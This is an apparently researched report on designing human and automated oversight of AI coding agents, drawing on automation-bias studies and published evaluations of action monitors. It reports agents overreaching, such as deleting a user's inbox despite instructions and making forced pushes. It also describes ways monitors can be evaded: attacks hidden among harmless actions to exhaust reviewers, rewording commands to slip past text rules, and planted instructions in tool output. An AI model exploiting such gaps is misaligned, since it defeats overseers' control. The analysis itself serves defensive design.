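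*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes two other simulator studies that support the same conclusion. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automation. In the second, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by for system failures. The researchers searched the data and found 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop. After experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

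In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including members of the original meta-analysis team, defended the lumberjack effect against the 2020 paper. Their most important objection is that the effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice, and the experiment included no such failure. The crews faced a plant valve that failed to close while the procedure system kept working, and a more capable assistant may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

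Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They argued that its awareness test should have asked operators what the readings currently were, not which ones were important, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open. They added that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems followed the predicted pattern, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

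Neither side has changed its position. Jamieson and Skraaning stand by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Endsley (2024) argues that problems in the study leave their claim unsupported. By then the argument had moved to the meaning of "automation failure." *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that the narrow definition leaves out cases it should cover. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes whether the display shows the crew what the automation is doing, because an accident can happen while the automation works as designed.

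The objection about the valve seems right, and it largely reconciles the results. The coding team will face both kinds of failure. When the agent proposes a dangerous deletion and the monitor flags it, the agent is like the valve and the monitor is like the procedure system, so more capable automation should help. When the monitor lets the deletion pass, the monitor itself has failed, and based on the laboratory results, we should expect people who have been relying on it to do badly.

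How much this matters depends on the kind of breakdown. If the monitor stops a share *c* of the dangerous actions, and people stop a share *r* of those it lets through, the two together stop

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions a day. Reviewers used to stop two of them without help, and a new monitor stops three. If the reviewers still catch 40% of what the monitor misses, an average of 3.8 are stopped each day. If the reviewers stop looking, the total is three, which is still better than two. Isolated misses are therefore a weak argument against a good monitor, even if people become useless as a backup. If the monitor breaks down completely, however, reviewers who have stopped looking would catch none of the five. The team can protect itself by pausing the agent whenever the monitor is down. The hardest case is a monitor that keeps running but cannot detect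 a new kind of danger, because nobody has a reason to pause the agent.

Attention probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The nuclear crews had procedures to carry out together, which gave them a reason to keep track of the plant, and the complacency experiments found poor monitoring mainly when people had other tasks. Similarly, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that automation can improve drivers' awareness if they have a reason to watch the road, but that their awareness falls below that of manual drivers when they turn to other activities. Displays may also matter. Training slides hosted by NASA repeat the lumberjack prediction and add that transparency can reduce the harm from failures by supporting situation awareness.

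A fair test would put professional crews in a realistic simulator and vary how much the assistant does. It would measure routine performance, then ask the crews for current readings just before making the assistant skip a step or recommend a wrong one. It would need enough crews to detect a moderate loss. If experienced operators coped with these failures equally well at every degree of automation, the lumberjack effect would seem limited to novices in laboratories.

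Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real systems by their overall degree of automation, and such a test would not resolve that objection. When they tried to classify six realistic plant scenarios from technical records, almost any ranking was possible, depending on the index they chose. They also cite a US aviation report that several airlines adopted policies with fixed levels of automation, then abandoned them because pilots combine an autopilot's features in ways that do not form a hierarchy. This is a good reason for the coding team to write down what its monitor does for each function and to ignore whether the whole arrangement counts as "medium" or "high."

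### Rules that users set in advance

A user can automate decisions without leaving the judgement to a model by setting a rule in advance, such as "never delete anything," which a program then applies to each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this arrangement with two others, using 113 people without professional software backgrounds.

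Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond it. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The first group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

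| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

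The main reason is that most rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Across the group, the agent attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 triggered prompts, of which participants approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved, when prompted, about nine-tenths of the overreach actions that ran in this group.

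Choosing "ask" would only have made this group resemble the one that approved each action. It did worse because its members approved more of the requests they saw, and Yan cannot say why. Even if the 31 requests blocked by "never" rules count as refusals, 60% of all overreach still ran, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. The difference is therefore not just due to those rules removing the worst requests before anyone saw them. Perhaps participants became complacent because they assumed their own rules already protected them, but the experiment did not test that. Recruitment does not explain the gap either. Nineteen of the 35 participants in this group joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for it, but the gap was even larger, at 25 points, among participants whom Yan had assigned at random.

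Participants also favored "ask" for private information, where 23 of the 35 chose it and 10 chose "never." None of the necessary actions touched private information, so "never" would have blocked two kinds of overreach without blocking any necessary actions. Participants could not have known what the agent would need, and caution about a blanket ban is reasonable. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in all. But participants did not always follow their own preferences when the prompt arrived. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take the action, then set the category to "ask." They approved 24 of those actions.

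An action can overreach without causing harm, and the simulation had no real stakes. Most people in every group approved one such action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the rules group still approved 61% of overreach prompts, compared with 32% in the group that decided everything individually.

In the automated review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three of the 11 necessary actions, and allowed the other eight necessary actions itself. Every overreach action that ran in this group ran because a person approved it. The weak point was therefore the decision rather than detection, although the 2014 meta-analysis advises leaving decisions with people. If the model had refused every action it doubted, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three necessary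 actions. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to show that a model should have that authority.

Both pieces of advice can be right because they address different risks. Making decisions keeps people able to cope when the automation stops, but it also exposes the system to their careless approvals while the automation is working. A team that can pause its agent with little disruption should worry more about careless approvals, while one that must keep a plant running should worry more about whether people can take over.

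Firm rules are still useful when it is clear which actions they cover. Before users choose an "ask" rule, Yan suggests showing them which actions it would send back to them. A system could also offer narrow rules based on past approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones. Rules for broad categories rely on a program to classify actions, and it makes mistakes. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending its low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Denying the agent access to the live database avoids the classification problem. A written instruction is much weaker. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox.

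### A decision table

The table separates a monitor's power to refuse from its power to allow because wrongly refusing an action delays an engineer, while wrongly allowing one can destroy the customer records. However, automatic permission accounts for most of the time saved, since nearly all actions are harmless.

The entries for diagnosis are partly judgement because most of the experiments compared whole packages of automation. The drawbacks in the third column apply if people have come to depend on the program, which is more likely when they have other work to do.

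| Function | Likely gain | Likely cost when the automation fails | Conditions that favour automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and highlighting cases | People spend their time on likely problems | Nobody looks at a problem that the program passes over | There are more cases than people can read, and someone still samples the rest |
| Diagnosing the problem | Quicker judgements, with less searching for context | A plausible wrong explanation misleads people who no longer form their own | People can check the evidence quickly, for instance by seeing the user's request beside the command |
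| Recommending a decision | Better and faster routine decisions | People follow bad advice, and decide more slowly when the advice stops | Tests show that the advice beats unaided reviewers, who have time and authority to reject it |
| Refusing without asking | Protection that does not depend on a tired person saying no | Legitimate work stops, or people rely on a block that never comes | The danger is clear, delay is cheap and users can appeal |
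| Allowing without asking | The largest saving in human time | Harm occurs before anyone has looked | The action changes nothing or is easy to undo, and the agent stops if the monitor does |
| Carrying out the decision | Action faster than a person can manage | People recover less well when they have to act by hand | Seconds matter, or the action is a simple block or pause that people still practise |

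## Setting what the automated monitor passes to a person

A monitor that refuses, allows or escalates actions needs a rule for choosing among the three. Most monitors in effect give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through but flags more harmless ones. The coding team also has to choose whether an alarm blocks the action automatically or sends a question to a person. In the second case, the alarm protects the company only if the person answers correctly.

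### How many alarms are real

A monitor's catch rate does not tell the team how often its alarms will be right, because that also depends on the base rate. Let *p* be the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. Out of *N* actions, it flags *Nph* dangerous ones and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* harmless ones, so

share of alarms that are real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

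A monitor that flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones would raise 4.5 real alarms and about 50 false ones on the team's 1,000 daily actions. Only 8% of its alarms would be real. If the supplier demonstrated the same monitor on a test set in which half the actions were dangerous, 95% of its alarms would be real.

Dividing the real alarms by the false ones separates the workload from the monitor:

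real alarms / false alarms = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *h*/*f*.

The first factor is 1/199 for the coding team, so the monitor must be 199 times as likely to flag a dangerous action as a harmless one for half of its alarms to be real. When problems are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of real alarms much more than catching the last few dangers does. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase that share from 8% to 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to 15%.

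### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic published error rates for its separate stages when it introduced the feature in March 2026. In that first version, most actions never reached the classifier. Fixed rules allowed read-only actions, such as file reads and searches, and edits to project files, which version control can restore. Users' own "always allow" rules still applied, but auto mode suspended the broadest ones, such as a rule approving every Python command, so that those commands would go to the classifier.

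Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gave a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. If it flagged the action, the same model received the same material again and was told to reason carefully, and its second answer determined whether the action was blocked.

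The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the outputs because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. But without them, if a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to cancel a particular job, the classifier could not tell whether the agent had looked up the job's name or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

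| | False alarms on 10,000 actions by employees | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the full pipeline still distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones better than the fast filter alone, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.6 compared with 2.9. If Anthropic had instead raised the fast filter's threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the filter would have caught roughly 59% of the overeager actions, compared with 83% for the full pipeline.

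In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, and has not necessarily agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

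The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### A day of alarms

On the coding team's 1,000 actions, the fast filter alone would raise about 89 alarms a day. It would catch 4.7 of the five dangerous actions, but about 85 alarms would be false, so only 5% would be real. The full pipeline would raise about eight alarms, half of them real, and catch 4.15 of the five. These figures are only illustrative, because the false-alarm and miss rates come from different datasets and neither describes this team's work. For instance, if the 10,000 employee actions included many trivial ones, the false-alarm rate on consequential actions would be higher.

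A team that dislikes the extra misses could instead have a person rule on the fast filter's 89 alarms. That person would have to stop 4.15 of the 4.67 real dangers among them, or 89%, to match automatic blocking by the full pipeline. Reviewers should catch more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught, because they have a warning and one in every 19 cases is dangerous, but even expert readers in ordinary breast screening caught only 70%.

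Splitting the day's actions by what each stage does with them shows where a person's time might be better spent.

| Result of the two stages | Actions a day | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter and slower check both flag it | 8 | 4.15 | 51% |
| Fast filter flags it, slower check clears it | 81 | 0.52 | 0.6% |
| Fast filter passes it | 911 | 0.33 | 0.04% |

A person who reviews the eight blocked actions can release the four harmless ones, but may also release a dangerous one by mistake. Their review cannot increase the number of dangerous actions stopped, because the pipeline has already blocked all eight.

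The two stages disagree about the 81 actions that the slower check clears, which is a reason to have a person review them, but only 0.6% are dangerous, barely more than in the whole stream. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 40 minutes a day. A perfect reviewer would find one dangerous action every two days, and a reviewer who caught 40% would find about one a week. There are about 155 harmless actions for each dangerous one, so the review makes sense only if the team would accept that many needless checks to give a person one more chance to stop a dangerous action. A team might accept that if its agents can reach customer records, but probably not if they only edit a test copy.

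### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals have the most experience with alarms that seldom matter. In medicine, alarm fatigue means responding more slowly or less often after many alarms that needed no action. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 cases of alarm-related harm, including 80 deaths, between January 2009 and June 2012, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*.

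Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward needed action. The fast filter's 5% lies between the two. In intensive care, 76% of these alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but most of those conditions did not need a response. The same problem arises when a coding monitor correctly identifies a deletion that the user wants.

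The researchers then measured how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by the number of unnecessary alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours, and used a statistical model to estimate a typical response time for each group.

| Unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
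|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In both settings, responses were significantly slower in the two higher groups than in the lowest, but the two higher groups did not differ significantly from each other. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients, so alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation. Bonafide and colleagues cite some experimental support for it from laboratory studies, in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or answered them more slowly, when many were false.

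The nurses may also have been making a reasonable inference, since someone who has checked dozens of false alarms from the same child's monitor has good reason to expect the next one to be false. A real emergency waits just as long whether fatigue or this inference causes the delay. A break can help a tired reviewer, but one who correctly expects 19 alarms in 20 to be false needs a more accurate monitor.

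More recent evidence suggests that a heavy alarm load slows some responses more than others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge a severe alarm and 132 seconds to acknowledge a milder one. The median for severe alarms rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while the median for milder alarms rose by one second for fewer than every five. Staff seem to have prioritised severe alarms as the load grew. However, staff can acknowledge an alarm without judging it correctly, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were real.

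The two busier Swedish departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. The coding team's 89 alarms would average about one every five minutes over an eight-hour day, so their number is less of a concern than how few of them are real. A separate kind of alarm for the worst dangers, such as deleting live data, may also help. Reviewers could still take that alarm seriously after many false alarms about minor matters, provided the team keeps that category small.

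### How much a reviewer can take

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the number of escalated cases affects the person who reviews them. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer stops a dangerous action with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, *s* is how quickly they tire beyond it, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is their lowest possible reliability. Turan set *s* to 0.02 and *r*ₘᵢₙ to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases, loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, and levels off at 20% after 65 cases.

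Turan combined this formula with 125 coding-agent actions that he had labeled by hand. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear-cut actions, and a language model scored the rest. Any action that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. The monitor let dangerous actions through without review when the threshold was high, and the reviewer became tired and approved them when it was low.

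| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangers that got through at that share | Dangers that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, the safest arrangement escalated fewer than 100% of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. He proposes studying real reviewers to find the true fatigue curve. His assumption that reviewers start out perfect also looks too generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

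The percentages in the second column are a poor guide for other teams. Turan chose hard cases, and two-thirds of his 125 actions needed human approval or a block, so a reviewer who saw 64% of them would still see mostly real problems. For the coding team, where one action in 200 is dangerous, the best escalation rate under the same formula is far lower. The next table applies the formula to a single reviewer with a capacity of 25 who starts fresh each day and encounters dangerous actions at random points.

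| What the reviewer sees | Reviews a day | Average reliability | Dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 24% | 1.2 of 5 |
| The fast filter's alarms | 89 | 60% | 2.8 of 5 |
| The full pipeline's alarms | 8 | 100% | 4.15 of 5 |

Having a person review the fast filter's alarms would stop as many dangers as automatic blocking with the full pipeline only if the reviewer's capacity were at least about 58. In the model, dividing the alarms among four people would also work, since each would see about 22 and never tire. But extra staff would not help if even a fresh reviewer misses most dangers, so the team should measure how well people judge the first few cases of the day before paying to keep their caseload down.

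Fatigue may also help an attacker. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack had no chance of success with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. This simulation depends on the same assumed fatigue curve.

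Any such calculation also depends on people agreeing on what counts as a false alarm. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human colleagues might agree more, but the team should have several engineers label the same sample before it compares thresholds. Otherwise a lower false-alarm rate may only mean that a more lenient engineer did the labeling.

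### Giving the monitor better evidence

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better information can reduce both, and in some cases no threshold is enough without it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes the command "make clean && make" to remove old build files and compile a program again. A file in the project determines what "make clean" deletes. In one project it removes only the old build files, while in another it removes the source code and its history, so a monitor that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

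Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each of an agent's commands in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records which files the command changes, whether the command reads passwords and whether it tries to connect to the internet. A language model compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves the command; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

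To test it, the researchers created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file it should not touch. They paired each task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They gave the same model different amounts of evidence.

| Evidence given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
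| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the model the full conversation reduced harm but increased false alarms, much as a lower threshold would. Letting it observe the effects reduced both. A weaker model gained less from the same evidence, which led it to block far fewer harmless twins but did not reduce harm.

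These tasks favor Caper because the researchers designed them to hide the danger from anyone reading the command. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share ending in harm was 19.7% with no monitor, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 14.8% was not measured on the product Anthropic's customers use. In a closer comparison inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same reviewing model, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share ending in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

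Caper would help the coding team most with damage to local files. The isolated copy has no network access, so an attempt to delete shared branches on a remote server would appear only as a failed connection. Testing a change to the live database would require a realistic copy of the database. A malicious program might also detect the test environment and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it.

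Auto mode can also miss a dangerous action because its rules never send it to the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the original version on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which resources the agent should change or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of state-changing actions were edits to project files, which the rules allowed automatically. When an agent lacked the usual command for cleaning something up, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

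Ji and colleagues chose unusually ambiguous requests, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. It does show that a published miss rate is a poor guide to a different kind of work. If the team's users often give vague instructions, an estimate of 4.15 dangers caught out of five is probably too optimistic. Monitors also start to miss some behaviour as the models they check change, so the team has to measure again after an update.

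Several of Anthropic's later changes gave the classifier more evidence. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, auto mode checked whether code was being uploaded to a public or private destination and looked for unsaved work before a command that might discard it. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets outside the company. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed many more blocked actions and a newer default model for the classifier.

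Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic published no matching false-alarm rate, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold. OpenAI reports that a program that reviews finished code found more of the real problems and raised a smaller proportion of false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code.

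### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a different boundary to decide what needs checking. It works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally blocks network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to act outside it, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewing agent instead, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

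The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This is not directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, which was measured on real cases. The reviewing agent also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. That rate assumes the users were right to approve every request, which is doubtful if they were approving without much thought.

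Unlike auto mode's original classifier, the reviewing agent receives tool output and can look up missing information, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. It could therefore check where a job's name came from, but it is also exposed to instructions planted in tool output. It never reviews what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there or make a harmful request look harmless.

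### Choosing the cases for a person

In both systems, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent with a reason, and a person becomes involved only if the agent cannot find an acceptable alternative or the blocks continue. The agent then responds to a false alarm by trying again, without taking up anyone's attention, so a team can keep a fairly cautious monitor without wearing out its reviewers. The agent still needs a way to reach someone when a block stops necessary work.

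The monitor should pass on only cases where the person has information it lacks. When auto mode's classifier missed a dangerous action, it had often recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it, which the user can settle in seconds. Instead of sending people all 81 actions that the slower check clears, the team could send only those the check classifies as destructive but authorized. The question should name the consequence, such as "This will delete four shared branches. Did you mean those?" The team would first have to count how many harmless actions this rule selects, because neither company has published a figure.

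Some actions may warrant a human decision even when the monitor classifies them as safe. Claude Code users can write "ask" rules for these actions. Anthropic says these rules take effect before the classifier and always bring up a prompt. A few narrow rules, such as one for uploading code to the shared repository, would take little of a reviewer's attention. When routine actions keep triggering reviews, OpenAI advises changing the boundary, for example by giving the agent access to one more folder, instead of having the reviewer approve the same thing indefinitely.

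These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written differently. For example, a rule for commands that begin with "git push" does not catch the same upload with an option between the two words. Denying the agent access is safer for an action that must never happen without a person's consent.

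## Deciding whether the person or the machine judges first

The team has to decide whether a reviewer sees the monitor's verdict before judging a case. A reviewer who opens a command labeled "high risk" starts from that label, while one who sees only the command and the user's request has to form their own opinion. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it can create |
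|---|---|---|
| The machine sorts cases and people read some more closely | Problems that people overlook when every case gets the same attention | A problem with a low score gets less scrutiny |
| The machine advises before the person judges | Problems the person would not have noticed alone | The person follows wrong advice, or takes silence as an all-clear |
| The person judges, then sees the advice | The same problems, plus some wrong advice that the person now has grounds to reject | The person sticks to a wrong first answer, and every case takes longer |
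| Both judge independently and someone settles disagreements | Problems that only one of them notices | The settler sides with whoever was wrong, and nobody re-examines a problem that both missed |

Breast screening is a good place to compare these arrangements because researchers have tried versions of all four, and later diagnoses show which judgements were right.

### Sorting cases by risk

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

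*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after a first reading without them. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

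In an interim analysis, the 7% of examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group, or one cancer per 14 examinations. Radiologists found one cancer per 212 examinations with scores of 8 or 9, and one per about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Since people tend to miss what they rarely find, sorting examinations by score may have made the few cancers with low scores harder to catch.

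Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the radiologists and designed the trial to use that influence. They reasoned that a low score would make a radiologist less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score would make them less inclined to dismiss a cancer. In signal detection theory, this means the score moves the radiologist's criterion in a useful direction when the score is right.

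*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

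| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The main safety test is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because a cancer that a single reader overlooks may appear later. That rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI-supported procedure passed, but the trial did not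 show that it prevents interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards (about 82 compared with 93, calculated from the published rates). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones were probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused harm. Early detection can save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second.

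An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

MASAI also tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benefit. The trial used one AI system at one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Two non-randomised studies that the panel cites also found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI, which makes it less likely that the result depends on that centre. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software.

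### Advice before judgement

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is wrong (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
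|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the study did not include radiologists working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so some of the drop could be due to harder mammograms. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led the radiologists to trust the AI more than they would trust a real system.

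AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI, then judge them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The tool's false alarms were less dangerous for these readers than its misses. When it wrongly marked healthy cases, the readers correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% without AI.

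Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). This change is small compared with the drop in detection, so readers may have seen some of these cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

Wrong advice can do this much damage and the advice can still be worth having. Suppose a machine misses a share *m* of all problems, people catch *L* percentage points fewer of those because they trust it, and they catch *G* points more of the rest. The advice helps overall if

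(1 − *m*)*G* > *mL*.

If wrong advice lowers detection of the cancers a machine misses by 32 points, as in Chen's study, a machine that misses 10% of cancers has to improve detection of the others by only about 4 points to make up for the loss. In Chen's test set, the machine missed 14 of 40 cancers, and at that rate the improvement would have to exceed 17 points. In earlier studies, the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, which may be why wrong advice did not spoil the trial's results.

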